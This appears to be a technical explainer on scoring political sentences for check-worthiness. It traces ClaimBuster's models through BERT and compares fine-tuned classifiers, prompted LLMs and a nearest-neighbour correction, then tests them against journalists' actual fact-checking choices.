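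| Experts' label | Called subjective | Called objective | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Non-factual | 157 | 574 | 731 |
| Unimportant factual | 5 | 58 | 63 |
| Check-worthy | 44 | 194 | 238 |

It classified 574 of the 731 non-factual sentences as objective. A filter that passed every sentence classified as objective would send 826 of the 1,032 sentences to the verifier, and 23.5% of those would be check-worthy. Check-worthy sentences make up 23.1% of the full set, so the filter would do barely better than picking 826 sentences at random. It would also miss 44 check-worthy claims.

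The second classifier uses hand-written rules and labels a sentence "unknown" when its confidence is low. It labeled only 25 sentences subjective, so filtering those out would save almost no fact-checking work, and four of them were check-worthy.

One reason for the failure is that a sentence can lack a factual claim without expressing an opinion. Arslan and colleagues train labellers with the example "I'm simply not going to do that", which is a statement of intent. Questions and announcements can also sound neutral. Politicians also often combine check-worthy claims with opinion, as when a candidate complains that spending is out of control and then gives a figure for the debt.

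Both classifiers date from the early 2000s, and a modern model might recognise opinions in debates far better, but it would still pass unimportant claims. The first classifier labelled 58 of the 63 unimportant claims objective, and did so correctly, since a claim like "Next Tuesday is Election day" is objective. An operator who wants the filter to select important claims has to give it examples labelled for importance.

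### From the first model to neural networks

The 2017 system was the second version. The first, described in Hassan, Li and Tremayne's *Detecting Check-worthy Factual Claims in Presidential Debates* (2015), used the same kinds of features but only 1,571 sentences, from the 2004, 2008 and 2012 debates. Using words and parts of speech as features, its SVM reached a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.65 on check-worthy sentences. No single model in the paper's results achieved both the 85% precision and the 65% recall given in its conclusion. The model with 0.85 precision, a random forest, had a recall of only 0.47. Using five times as many sentences in 2017 raised the SVM's precision by about three points and its recall by about two.

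The reliance on numbers soon looked like a weakness. Jimenez and Li (2018), in *An Empirical Study on Identifying Sentences with Salient Factual Statements*, point out that someone could use it to flood the system with junk or to hide a claim from it. They wrote a few test sentences to show the problem:

| Sentence | SVM | Neural model A | Neural model B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| I ate 500 apples. | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
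| 534 apples on three tables, left out for a precisely stated time (paraphrased) | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| Iraq does not have weapons of mass destruction. | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Millions of illegal immigrants voted last year. | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.014 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the SVM would send the apples on the tables to the verifier and stop the claim about Iraq.

The two neural models start from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words and are learned from huge amounts of text. Words with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so the models can use words that are rare in the debates. The next layers process groups of two to four neighbouring words, and then a type of network called an LSTM processes the sentence in both directions. The models therefore take word order into account, unlike the SVM. Models A and B differ in one of their three sources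 of embeddings, and their mistakes are nearly opposite. Model A accepts the sentence about apples, while Model B rejects it along with the claims about Iraq and immigrants. Jimenez and Li suggest combining such models.

The researchers also added 2,000 computer-generated strings of mostly numbers to the training data, labeled "non-factual". The two-class neural models then correctly rejected an average of 81% of 500 new strings of the same kind, up from 7%. Their results on ordinary sentences stayed about the same. However, the same script generated the training and test strings, so this doesn't show that the models would resist a more inventive attacker. The added strings also made the SVM reject nearly everything, so it found just 1% of check-worthy sentences.

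Accuracy on ordinary sentences did not clearly improve. The two-class neural models averaged a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.59 on check-worthy sentences, below the SVM's cross-validation results from 2017, but those averages include some poor models and the test sentences were different. Jimenez and Li's own SVM did far worse on those sentences, with a precision of 0.28. They attribute this to overfitting, but a mistake in preparing the test sentences could also explain such a large drop, since SVMs did well on ClaimBuster data both before and after this study. The same problem may affect the SVM scores in the table above.

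### Adversarial training

The larger gain came with transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. In *Gradient-Based Adversarial Training on Transformer Networks for Detecting Check-Worthy Factual Claims* (2020), Meng, Devasier and colleagues started with BERT, a Google model with about 110 million adjustable numbers. BERT had already learned general patterns of English from billions of words, and they trained it further on ClaimBuster's labels.

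A model that large can simply memorise a few thousand sentences, so the group added adversarial training. For each batch of sentences, it works like this:

1. The model converts the words to embeddings and predicts a label, and the program computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction is.
2. The program calculates the gradient g, which shows how changing the embeddings would raise the loss fastest.
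3. It shifts the embeddings a small fixed distance ε in that direction, adding r = ε × g ÷ ‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of g.
4. The model predicts again from the shifted embeddings, which gives a second loss.
5. Training adjusts the model to reduce the first loss plus λ times the second, with λ = 0.1.

The shift makes the sentence slightly harder to classify without changing its label. A model that has to classify both versions correctly can't depend on tiny details of the training sentences. Despite the name, the method isn't a defence against people trying to fool the system. Meng and colleagues leave that for future work and note that replacing words with synonyms can change a model's output.

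The older models were retrained on the same data for comparison. F1, in the last column, combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). All figures are for check-worthy sentences.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SVM | 0.797 | 0.724 | 0.759 |
| LSTM | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.771 |
| BERT | 0.815 | 0.838 | 0.826 |
| BERT with adversarial training | 0.845 | 0.833 | 0.839 |

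Out of 100 check-worthy sentences, the SVM missed 28 and the final model missed 17. Nearly all of that improvement came from BERT. Adversarial training raised precision by three points, which saves some verification calls, but it slightly lowered recall, so it doesn't reduce the number of missed claims.

The final F1 of 0.839 is not directly comparable with the 0.695 that the SVM achieved in 2017. By 2020 the group had merged unimportant claims with non-factual sentences, and it kept only 9,674 sentences on which at least two high-quality labellers had agreed unanimously. Discarding disputed sentences makes the test easier. The SVM's own F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.759 between the two papers, with only small changes to its features. So about six points of the 14-point difference probably come from the new data and task, and eight from the better model.

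The improvement barely shows in nDCG, a ranking measure that Meng and colleagues also report. nDCG gives most credit for check-worthy sentences near the top of the list. The SVM scored 0.977 and the final model 0.989, although their recall differed by 11 points.

The transformer also did better on the 2019 CheckThat! data, where "check-worthy" means that FactCheck.org chose to check the sentence. Trained on ClaimBuster's labels, it found 68% of those sentences, compared with 49% for the SVM, but the precision of both was below 8%. When the group trained it on the competition's data instead, it ranked the sentences better but labelled so few as check-worthy that recall fell to 2%. Fewer than 3% of those training sentences were check-worthy, so the model seldom gave a sentence a probability above one half. A much lower threshold would have recovered some of the claims it missed.

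Meng and colleagues also compared the two models' scores on 100 sentences from a January 2020 Democratic debate. The new transformer's scores bunched near 0 and 1, while the SVM's were more spread out. For a sentence claiming that the US loses millions of lives a year to homicide, the SVM gave 0.60 and the transformer 0.9999. The researchers consider the transformer's sharper scores easier to interpret. But about 15% of the sentences it classified as check-worthy in cross-validation were not, so scores so close to 1 are probably overconfident. They are the network's raw outputs, without the adjustment that Platt scaling makes with A and B. A threshold that worked for the SVM may therefore pass a very different share of sentences with the transformer.

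### Is ClaimBuster still running?

ClaimBuster has offered a public API through which other programs can send sentences and get scores back. According to Meng and colleagues, by early 2020 the university's own projects had called it more than 47 million times and the Duke Reporters' Lab more than 456,000 times. At the time, the group was putting its neural models online for public use. Li (2021) still listed *The Washington Post*, *The New York Times* and PolitiFact among the recipients of Duke's daily emails.

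Meng, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) published an expanded journal version of the transformer paper. It analyzes how the deployed system had performed and lists an API and several demos among the project's public releases. In December 2025 the ClaimBuster website, *Automated Live Fact-Checking*, still had buttons for finding claims in a text and checking a single claim.

The website doesn't identify the model behind its scores. The model is most likely the adversarially trained transformer, because that is the group's newest published model and the one the group said it was deploying in 2020. It is less certain that the API still responds to requests reliably, because a working web page doesn't show that it does.

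Developers can use ClaimBuster's method without depending on the service. The ClaimBuster repository contains code to train the SVM, the LSTM and the adversarial transformer, under a licence that allows anyone to use and modify it. According to RepositoryStats' *utaresearch / claimbuster-spotter*, the code last changed around early 2024, so it may need some work to run with current software. Running a private copy also keeps the scores stable. If the university replaced the model behind its API, the same sentence could score 0.99 instead of 0.60, and a filter with a fixed threshold would start passing different sentences without warning.

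## Choosing a scoring model today

Someone building a filter now has four main options. A fine-tuned classifier is a small language model trained further on labelled sentences, like the Texas group's version of BERT. A small prompted model follows a written rule, usually with a few examples, and gets no extra training. A frontier model, one of the most capable models from a large AI company, also follows a prompt but usually runs on that company's servers. A correction layer adjusts the score from any of these models using similar sentences that people have already labelled.

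Two papers from 2026 cover all four. *Multilingual Fact-Checking at Scale* (Amatya and Setty, 2026) measured the cost of scoring, and *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (Amatya, Venktesh V and Setty, 2026) tested a correction layer. Amatya and Setty work at Factiverse, a fact-checking company, and have an interest in the results because both papers test its classifier. The classifier is a fine-tuned version of XLM-RoBERTa, a 560-million-parameter model trained on text in 100 languages.

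| Option | What it needs | Cost per 1,000 sentences | F1 on check-worthy sentences, 2016 debates |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa | Thousands of labelled sentences and a graphics processor | $0.002 | 0.51 |
| Small prompted model | A written rule, a few examples and a graphics processor | $0.03 (Qwen3-8b) | 0.52 (Gemma 3 4B) |
| Frontier model | A written rule, a few examples and permission to send text to an outside company | $0.25 (GPT-5.2), $4.35 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.69 (GPT-5.2), 0.63 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
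| Small model with correction | One of the first two, plus one or two thousand labelled sentences | Slightly more than the model alone | 0.63 (XLM-RoBERTa), 0.57 (Gemma 3 4B) |

### What it costs to score a sentence

Amatya and Setty ran the classifier on a data-centre graphics processor, where it took 1.3 milliseconds per sentence. Qwen3-8b, an open model with 8 billion parameters, took 135 milliseconds on the same hardware. GPT-5.2 took 413 milliseconds over the internet and Claude Opus 4.6 took 1.7 seconds. One Claude call in twenty took more than five seconds. The classifier had an advantage because it processed 16 sentences at a time, while the language models processed one at a time.

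None of these prices matters much for a single debate. Scoring 1,460 sentences with GPT-5.2 would cost about 37 cents. But at Full Fact's volume of about a third of a million sentences per weekday, the daily bill would be less than a dollar for the classifier, about $83 for GPT-5.2 and about $1,450 for Claude.

The prices for the two self-hosted models are rough estimates based on how fast they run. They seem to assume that the processor is always busy, so a filter that runs only during speeches would cost more per sentence. They also imply different hourly prices for the same processor. At the hourly price implied for the classifier, the cost of Qwen3-8b would rise from 3 cents per 1,000 sentences to about 20 cents, close to the price of GPT-5.2.

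The prices for frontier models assume a one-word answer. The prompt in the correction study asked for a score and a justification of up to 100 words, and companies charge for every word a model generates, so the prompt that produced the F1 scores in the table costs more than the prices listed. A developer could leave out the justification, but that might change the scores.

Prompted models also don't always answer in the required format, whereas a classifier always returns a number. Amatya and Setty had to convert about 7% of GPT-5.2's replies and 11% of Claude's into a yes or no, because those replies were something like "it depends".

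### How prompted models caught up

Early comparisons favoured fine-tuned models. Hyben, Kula and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual and Multi-topical Benchmark of Fine-tuned Language models and Large Language Models*, reported a balanced accuracy (the average of the recall on each class) of 91% for the best fine-tuned model and 78% for GPT-4 on text in several languages. Setty (2024), in *Surprising Efficacy of Fine-Tuned Transformers for Fact-Checking over Larger Language Models*, also found fine-tuned models better than GPT-4 at claim detection. However, Hyben, Kula and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a text contained a check-worthy claim without defining "check-worthy".

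*Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (Majer and Šnajder, 2024) tested language models prompted with the instructions given to human labellers. One of them, GPT-4, was tested on ClaimBuster's 1,032 screening sentences, a fairly easy test because the experts had agreed on every label. When the prompt contained only a question, GPT-4's F1 on check-worthy sentences was 0.805, about the same as an SVM's 0.799. With definitions and examples added, it reached 0.927, almost matching a fine-tuned BERT's 0.938.

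More detail in the prompt didn't always help. On a set of environmental claims, GPT-4 scored 0.773 with a short task definition and 0.596 with the full guidelines. Adding the four preceding sentences as context to the full ClaimBuster prompt lowered the score from 0.927 to 0.872. Majer and Šnajder also warn that GPT-4 may have seen the ClaimBuster labels in training, since they had been public for years. The same could be true of newer models.

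In the correction study, frontier models overtook the deployed classifier. Amatya and colleagues used 2,740 sentences from the 2016 debates and a prompt with an example of each of six levels of check-worthiness. They report weighted F1, which averages the two classes' F1 scores in proportion to class size. GPT-5.2 scored 0.843 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.832, compared with 0.789 for XLM-RoBERTa. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may do better. But the study doesn't include a classifier trained only for English, which Amatya and colleagues say could beat their multilingual one.

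The cost study found the opposite order in English, apparently with the same classifier. It used macro-F1, which gives both classes equal weight. The same measure can be worked out for the debates:

| Model | Cost study, English | 2016 debates |
|---|---:|---:|
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The test sentences in the cost study came from Factiverse's own service, as did some of the classifier's training data, so the classifier had trained on similar sentences. The prompt also differed, asking whether a search engine could verify the sentence and giving "Apple's CEO is Tim Cook" as an example of a yes. A model that follows this prompt will pass many trivial facts, which lowers its score if the labels take importance into account. The English results are also uncertain because the paper gives GPT-5.2's score as 0.62 in a table and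 0.85 in the text. A developer choosing between these models should write the labelling rule into the prompt and compare them on sentences from the filter's real input.

### Correcting a score with labelled neighbours

Amatya and colleagues call their correction method nearest neighbour prediction-powered inference (NN-PPI). It estimates how wrong a model usually is on sentences like the one being scored, then adjusts the score by that amount without changing the model.

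1. The developer collects labelled sentences, and the model scores each of them once. For the debate test, the researchers used 1,314 sentences from 2012, half of them check-worthy.
2. For each new sentence, the model produces a score ĉ.
3. The system finds the k labelled sentences closest in meaning, by comparing embeddings.
4. For each of these neighbours, it subtracts the model's score ĉⱼ from the label Yⱼ, which is 1 for check-worthy and 0 otherwise.
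5. It adds the average of these errors to the new sentence's score.

The corrected score θ is therefore

θ = ĉ + (1/k) × Σ(Yⱼ − ĉⱼ).

Suppose a small model gives the mayoral candidate's line "This city deserves better than what it has been getting" a score of 0.80, which is far too high. With k = 3, the system might find these invented neighbours:

| Labelled neighbour | Label | Model's score | Error |
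|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Working families deserve better than this. | 0 | 0.70 | −0.70 |
| Our schools have waited long enough. | 0 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| Crime in this city has doubled in ten years. | 1 | 0.80 | +0.20 |

The average error is −1.10 ÷ 3 = −0.37, so the corrected score is 0.80 − 0.37 = 0.43. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter now rejects the sentence.

The same formula can be rearranged as the neighbours' average label plus the difference between the new sentence's score and the neighbours' average score. In this example, that gives 0.33 + (0.80 − 0.70) = 0.43. The labels supply most of the result, and the model's scores only adjust it for how much more check-worthy this sentence looks than its neighbours. If a model gives every sentence the same score, the method just averages the neighbours' labels.

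These are the results on the 2016 debates with k = 10:

| Model | Weighted F1 before | Weighted F1 after | Check-worthy F1 before | Check-worthy F1 after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.843 | 0.846 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.832 | 0.858 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa | 0.789 | 0.820 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.568 | 0.760 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.638 | 0.734 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
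| Gemma 3 270M | 0.114 | 0.721 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

Gemma 3 is a family of small open models from Google, and the number in each name is its parameter count. Before the correction, the 270M model called nearly every sentence check-worthy, which makes its improvement look very large. Averaging the neighbours' labels without a language model gives a weighted F1 of about 0.71 and a check-worthy F1 of about 0.54. The two smallest models add almost nothing to those scores, and Gemma 3 4B adds about three points of check-worthy F1.

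On 317 English sentences from CheckThat! 2024, the method also raised XLM-RoBERTa's weighted F1 from 0.754 to 0.837 and Claude's from 0.855 to 0.899. But Gemma 3 1B scored 0.761 with the method, below the 0.803 from averaging labels alone.

How well the correction works depends on the number of neighbours, k. On the debates with k = 3, it lowered XLM-RoBERTa's weighted F1 to 0.767 and GPT-5.2's to 0.817, because three sentences give a noisy estimate of the error. A developer would have to choose k using a separate set of labelled sentences.

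Sentences on similar topics can differ in whether they're worth checking, and some corrections go badly wrong. With Gemma 3 4B and k = 3, the correction correctly raised the score of a claim about what President Obama had said about keeping your doctor from 0.10 to 0.80. But it also lowered the score of a check-worthy claim, "But the Middle East still controls a lot of the prices", from 0.70 to −0.03.

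A score of −0.03 can't be a probability. The paper calls the method calibration but doesn't test whether 30% of the sentences that score 0.3 are check-worthy. It also doesn't compare the method with Platt scaling, which is simpler.

The method produces a confidence interval for each score too, which is wider when the neighbours' errors vary more:

θ ± 1.96 × σ ÷ √k,

where σ is the standard deviation of the neighbours' errors. In the example above, this gives 0.43 ± 0.46. Intervals like these are supposed to contain the right answer 95% of the time. On the debates they did so 65% of the time with k = 3 and only 47% with k = 10. For check-worthy sentences, the figures were 54% and 33%. A likely reason is that the formula measures uncertainty about an average, which shrinks as k grows, while the right answer for any one sentence is always 0 or 1. Amatya and colleagues suggest treating the intervals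 only as a rough guide to which scores are less certain.

Applying the method to a classifier requires its probability that a sentence is check-worthy, even when it rejects the sentence. The paper's appendix instead describes the score as the probability of whichever class the classifier chose, which would give a confidently rejected sentence a score near 1. The labelled neighbours should also be examples the classifier has not seen. In this study they came from ClaimBuster's training data, which the classifier had probably seen, so its errors on them may have been unusually small.

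### Why weighted F1 flatters a filter

In the 2016 test set, 2,015 of the 2,740 sentences are not check-worthy, so the F1 on those sentences makes up almost three-quarters of the weighting in the weighted F1. A filter that rejected everything would be useless, but it would have an F1 of 0.85 on those sentences and zero on check-worthy ones, for a weighted F1 of 0.62. The uncorrected Gemma 3 4B scored lower, at 0.568, because it passed too many sentences, not because it missed many claims.

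The F1 for check-worthy sentences is a better guide, but it still hides the balance between missed claims and wasted verification calls. The paper doesn't give precision and recall for its larger models. However, they follow from the two classes' F1 scores and sizes:

| Model | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| XLM-RoBERTa | 34% | 56% | 97% | 73% |
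| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 70% | 89% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62% | 68% | 77% | 73% |

Before the correction, XLM-RoBERTa missed about two-thirds of the check-worthy claims, despite a respectable weighted F1 of 0.789. The correction raised weighted F1 by only three points but recovered more than a fifth of all the check-worthy claims. Weighted F1 is misleading in the other direction for Gemma 3 4B, where it rose by 19 points while recall fell from 90% to about 63%.

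XLM-RoBERTa had a precision of 97% at a threshold of 0.5, so the threshold was much too strict for a filter. Lowering it would also have recovered claims, without the labelled neighbours that the correction needs. The study doesn't show whether the correction works better than a lower threshold, so lowering the threshold is the simpler change for a developer to try first.

For English text, a fine-tuned classifier is still the best choice for anyone with several thousand suitable labels, because it costs almost nothing to run and keeps the text in-house. Without labels, a frontier model with a carefully written rule is the quickest way to start, and it is affordable for a few debates a week. The correction layer makes the most sense for a model that the developer can't retrain. It might also help when editors change their minds about what is worth checking, since they could relabel the stored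 sentences. Amatya and colleagues leave that for future work.

### Looking up background before deciding

All these models judge a sentence from its wording and whatever they learned in training. ContextClaim, Li and colleagues' method, looks up background information first. It finds the names in a sentence, searches Wikipedia for each one and picks the most relevant extract. A language model then condenses the extracts into a summary of about 150 words, and the classifier takes both the summary and the sentence as input. For the sentence about Phineas and Ferb, the summary should show that they are fictional.

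Li and colleagues tested whether this helps models recognise checkable claims, without considering importance. They used COVID-19 tweets from CheckThat! 2022 and sentences from political speeches. The table gives F1 for fine-tuned models, in percent, with summaries written by GPT-4o:

| Fine-tuned model | Tweets, sentence only | Tweets, with background | Speeches, sentence only | Speeches, with background |
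|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | 76.5 | 77.2 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| RoBERTa | 78.5 | 78.6 | 89.4 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.2 | 75.3 | 77.5 | 80.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.4 | 78.2 | 88.1 | 85.4 |

Background information barely improved the best model, RoBERTa, and it made Mistral worse on speeches. For models prompted without examples, it raised F1 by about one point on speeches and by less on tweets. When the prompt included three examples, adding background left F1 on tweets unchanged or slightly lower. Tweets probably had more room for improvement because the system found names in 92% of them, compared with 38% of the speech sentences.

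Background also changed which mistakes the models made. On 251 tweets, the fine-tuned Llama 3 missed 7 checkable claims with background, down from 23 without it, while its wrong passes rose from 71 to 86. That is a good trade for a filter if verification takes few resources. With summaries by Mistral, RoBERTa's wrong passes fell from 63 to 48, but its missed claims rose from 13 to 18.

The main problem is that the lookup is slow and expensive. Summarising 3,324 tweets took about 18 hours and cost about $5. That is $1.50 per 1,000 sentences, six times the price of asking GPT-5.2 directly and about 750 times the price of the XLM-RoBERTa classifier. The filter would have to run the lookup on every sentence, including greetings, and each lookup takes about 20 seconds, almost a third as long as a full check with ClaimCheck.

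Reusing the summaries for verification would make up for some of the work of looking them up. In a test on 6,666 claims from FEVER, a standard fact-checking dataset, adding them raised GPT-4o's F1 from 88.4% to 89.5% at judging whether a claim was true. But the filter would still need summaries for all the sentences it filters out. A developer could avoid most of the lookups by limiting them to sentences that contain a name and score close to the threshold.

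### Languages other than English

Fine-tuned models seem to have a larger advantage in other languages. Hyben and colleagues trained and tested models on the 16 languages of their MultiCW dataset. The best fine-tuned model, mDeBERTa, classified 92% of the texts correctly, while the best of 15 prompted models reached 79%. The prompted models are older ones, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their results depended heavily on the prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, scored 59% with one prompt and 75% with another. On four languages that weren't in the training data, mDeBERTa scored 87% and XLM-RoBERTa 81%.

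The way the dataset was built probably exaggerates this advantage. mDeBERTa scored 97% on the formal texts, where Wikipedia's style can reveal the label, and 88% on the informal ones, which have a similar weakness. For 11 of the 16 languages, the original sources had no informal texts labelled "not check-worthy", so the researchers added machine translations from English, which a model could learn to recognise and label the same way. Consistent with this, the fine-tuned models scored 96–98% on Portuguese, French and German, which relied on translations, but only 80–81% on Arabic, where the original data included thousands of informal texts labelled "not check-worthy".

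Amatya and Setty's results for 114 languages are much closer. Claude Opus 4.6 had an average macro-F1 of 0.75, the fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa 0.73, GPT-5.2 0.68 and Qwen3-8b 0.47. XLM-RoBERTa's scores varied less across languages, while GPT-5.2's dropped to 0.42 in Nepali. All the non-English sentences were machine translations, so the models couldn't use signs of translation to guess the label, but the test may not reflect how people write in those languages. *Performance unfairness of large language models in cross language* (2026) also reports that fine-tuning narrowed the differences between languages more than better prompts did, especially for check-worthiness scores.

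The nearest-neighbour correction has no published results in languages other than English. The CheckThat! 2024 data includes Arabic, Dutch and Spanish, but Amatya and colleagues used only the English part, and their embedding model for finding neighbours was trained mainly on English. A developer working in another language would need a multilingual embedding model, and should test any of these options on a few hundred sentences originally written in that language.

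## Testing whether the filter passes the right sentences

In cross-validation, ClaimBuster found about two-thirds of the check-worthy sentences, but those sentences came from the same debates as the training data, and the same people had labelled them. In use, a filter must also handle new speakers, new topics and sometimes a different kind of text. Three tests of ClaimBuster covered these conditions, using the 2016 debates, a sample of tweets and the daily work of American fact-checkers.

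### What journalists checked in the 2016 debates

Hassan and colleagues scored what the candidates said in the 21 primary debates of 2015–16 and compared the scores with the claims that CNN and PolitiFact had checked. They chose those two organisations because both publish verdicts on true claims as well as false ones. Sentences that CNN checked averaged 0.433, while the rest averaged 0.258. For PolitiFact the averages were 0.438 and 0.258.

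Gaps this large across so many sentences can't be due to chance, so journalists tended to choose the sentences that ClaimBuster scored higher. This supports using the scores to rank sentences, but gives less support to filtering them at a threshold of 0.5. The average checked sentence scored below that threshold, so the filter would have stopped some of the sentences journalists chose.

The paper doesn't report how many of CNN's sentences scored under 0.5. Since no score is below zero, their average of 0.433 means at least 13% did, and the real share is probably much larger. Only 776 Republican sentences (5.06%) and 484 Democratic sentences (6.73%) scored above 0.5, or about 5.6% overall. In the earlier general-election debates, labellers had called 23.5% of sentences check-worthy. If the primary debates were similar, recall at 0.5 was about a quarter at most, even if every sentence above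 the threshold deserved checking.

In *Tathya*, Patwari, Goldwasser and Bagchi (2017) ran ClaimBuster with a threshold of 0.5 on the three presidential debates and one vice-presidential debate of autumn 2016. It found only 14.8% of the statements that the broadcaster NPR had checked (recall), and 22.6% of the statements it selected were ones NPR had checked (precision). The paper also reports results for 15 of the primary debates and a speech by Donald Trump, counting a statement as check-worthy if any of eight news organisations had checked it. Recall on these was 32% and precision 19%, apparently at the same threshold.

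A lower threshold would have recovered some of these claims, but the ranking was also weak. In *A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates*, Gencheva, Koychev and colleagues (2019) used the public version of ClaimBuster to rank 5,415 sentences from the autumn debates. Journalists at nine news organisations had selected an average of 220 sentences per debate. Passing ClaimBuster's top 220 or so sentences from each debate would have caught 35% of the journalists' selections, compared with 16% for sentences picked at random.

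In the primary debates, the economy made up about half of both the fact-checks and the sentences that ClaimBuster scored 0.5 or higher. The shares for international affairs, immigration and crime also matched closely. Social issues were an exception among the main topics, with about 9% of the fact-checks but 2% of the high-scoring sentences. These percentages are rough because a program assigned the topics by counting keywords. In a trial on two debates, it found a topic for 57 of the 83 sentences that had one, and six of those 57 were wrong.

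### Fact-checkers' choices are an incomplete answer key

All these figures treat the journalists' selections as the right answers. This makes the filter look less precise than it is, because newsrooms leave many deserving claims unchecked. Of the 880 sentences that at least one of the nine organisations selected from the autumn debates, 492 were selected by only one organisation, and only one was selected by all nine.

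Patwari and colleagues tested how much the journalists had left out. They gave two students 1,177 sentences with the fact-checked ones marked and asked them to find similar sentences that also deserved checking. The students agreed on another 145, probably at least twice as many as the journalists had checked in that sample. Fact-checkers also comment only once when a candidate makes the same claim three times, according to the *Overview of the CLEF-2018 CheckThat! Lab* (2018), so the lab's organisers labelled the other instances themselves. Without those labels, a filter that passed all three sentences would be scored as right once and wrong twice.

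The number of sentences an organisation checks has a large effect on precision too. Gencheva and colleagues took ClaimBuster's top 50 sentences from each autumn debate and compared them with the choices of different newsrooms:

| Who selected the sentences | Share of all sentences selected | Share of ClaimBuster's top 50 selected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any of the nine organisations | 16% | 41% |
| NPR | 6.9% | 18% |
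| PolitiFact | 4.7% | 21% |
| CNN | 3.2% | 8.5% |
| The Washington Post | 1.8% | 4.5% |

ClaimBuster's list is the same in every row, but its precision ranges from 4.5% to 41%. In every row except PolitiFact's, its precision is roughly two and a half times that of random picks, so most of the variation comes from how much each newsroom checked.

Someone testing a filter for an automated verifier should have people label every sentence in a sample, using the rule the filter is supposed to follow. Journalists' past choices of which claims to check are still useful for spotting neglected topics.

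### From debates to tweets

The Texas group's second test used a different kind of text. From 27 million tweets by politicians and news organisations, the researchers removed junk and non-political posts and drew a random 1,000. They labelled 39 of these check-worthy and ranked all 1,000 with the model trained on debates. The paper reports precision, and the other columns follow from it:

| Tweets taken from the top | Precision | Check-worthy tweets found | Recall |
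|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.50 | 5 | 13% |
| 50 | 0.30 | 15 | 38% |
| 100 | 0.19 | 19 | 49% |
| 200 | 0.145 | 29 | 74% |
| 500 | 0.07 | 35 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 39 | 100% |

The 10 debate sentences that ClaimBuster ranked highest were all check-worthy, as were nearly all of the top 100. The test on tweets differed in that check-worthy tweets are much rarer than check-worthy debate sentences, and tweets are written differently from speech.

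A calculation can separate the two effects. In cross-validation on debates, ClaimBuster passed 67% of the check-worthy sentences with a precision of 72%, which means it also passed about 8% of the others. Suppose it worked exactly as well on tweets:

- Check-worthy tweets passed: 39 × 0.67 ≈ 26
- Other tweets passed: 961 × 0.079 ≈ 76
- Precision: 26 ÷ (26 + 76) ≈ 25%

So the lower base rate alone would cut precision from 72% to about 25%, even with the filter's error rate unchanged, because there are far more tweets for it to pass by mistake. By this calculation, the top 100 would contain about 26 check-worthy tweets, but it contained 19. The remaining difference probably comes from the new kind of text, since the model was trained on debates, which don't contain hashtags, links or Twitter's abbreviations.

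The base rate doesn't affect recall in this calculation, so the drop from 67% to 49% better measures how much the change of text hurts the filter. The measure is still imprecise because it depends on only 39 tweets. Training on tweets might reverse that drop, but any filter that makes some mistakes will have lower precision when check-worthy sentences are rare.

A filter with low precision can still be useful for an automated verifier. Passing only the top 200 tweets would include 29 of the 39 check-worthy ones and avoid 80% of the verification calls.

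### Tech & Check Alerts

The Duke Reporters' Lab tested ClaimBuster on working journalists through Tech & Check Alerts, its daily emails to national fact-checkers. During the 2018 midterm campaign, each email had one list of 25 statements from the previous day's CNN transcripts and another of 25 from the Twitter accounts of candidates and state parties. The Lab set no fixed score threshold, so the 25th statement could score much lower on the day after a dull debate than on a busy day.

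The alerts led to their first published fact-check in January 2018, the month they began. Rick Santorum, a former senator, had said on CNN that a proposed immigration bill would have put 10 million people on a path to staying in the country. Glenn Kessler, who ran *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker, found the claim in an alert and wrote about it. "I had actually looked at that transcript but I missed that claim," he told Poynter (2018), a journalism institute. Experienced fact-checkers also miss claims, so a fair test compares the filter's recall with theirs rather than with perfect recall.

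McKinney (2018) reports in *Tech & Check Alerts aim to ease the workload of fact-checkers* that fact-checkers had published seven articles based on the alerts by early April. The pace then dropped, and by August the total was 11, six of which had appeared in the first several weeks. Even if every email had contained only 25 statements, 11 articles would be about one for every 500 statements.

Adair and colleagues interviewed fact-checkers at three of the organisations to find out why. Besides busy schedules and too many unusable statements, the researchers found three problems that had little to do with how well ClaimBuster recognises claims:

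- The CNN list kept including statements by the network's own journalists, whom fact-checkers don't check. The Lab's software couldn't reliably remove them because the transcripts had errors and CNN's online staff lists were out of date.
- Many tweets concerned close local races. Kessler called them "a little too granular" for a national audience.
- The emails opened with the same words every day, and readers learned to ignore them, much as people ignore banner advertisements.

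The fact-checkers didn't necessarily want shorter lists. Eugene Kiely, the director of FactCheck.org, said "the more claims the better, always", as long as someone removed the clutter.

In September 2018, the Lab tried a different approach with *The News & Observer*, a newspaper in North Carolina. Each day, a journalist at the Lab read ClaimBuster's 50 top-scoring tweets from politicians in the state, deleted the irrelevant ones and wrote a short note on why the rest might be worth checking. One October morning she sent two tweets by a candidate for the state legislature, about proposed amendments on voter ID and on hunting and fishing, and a reporter chose both the same day.

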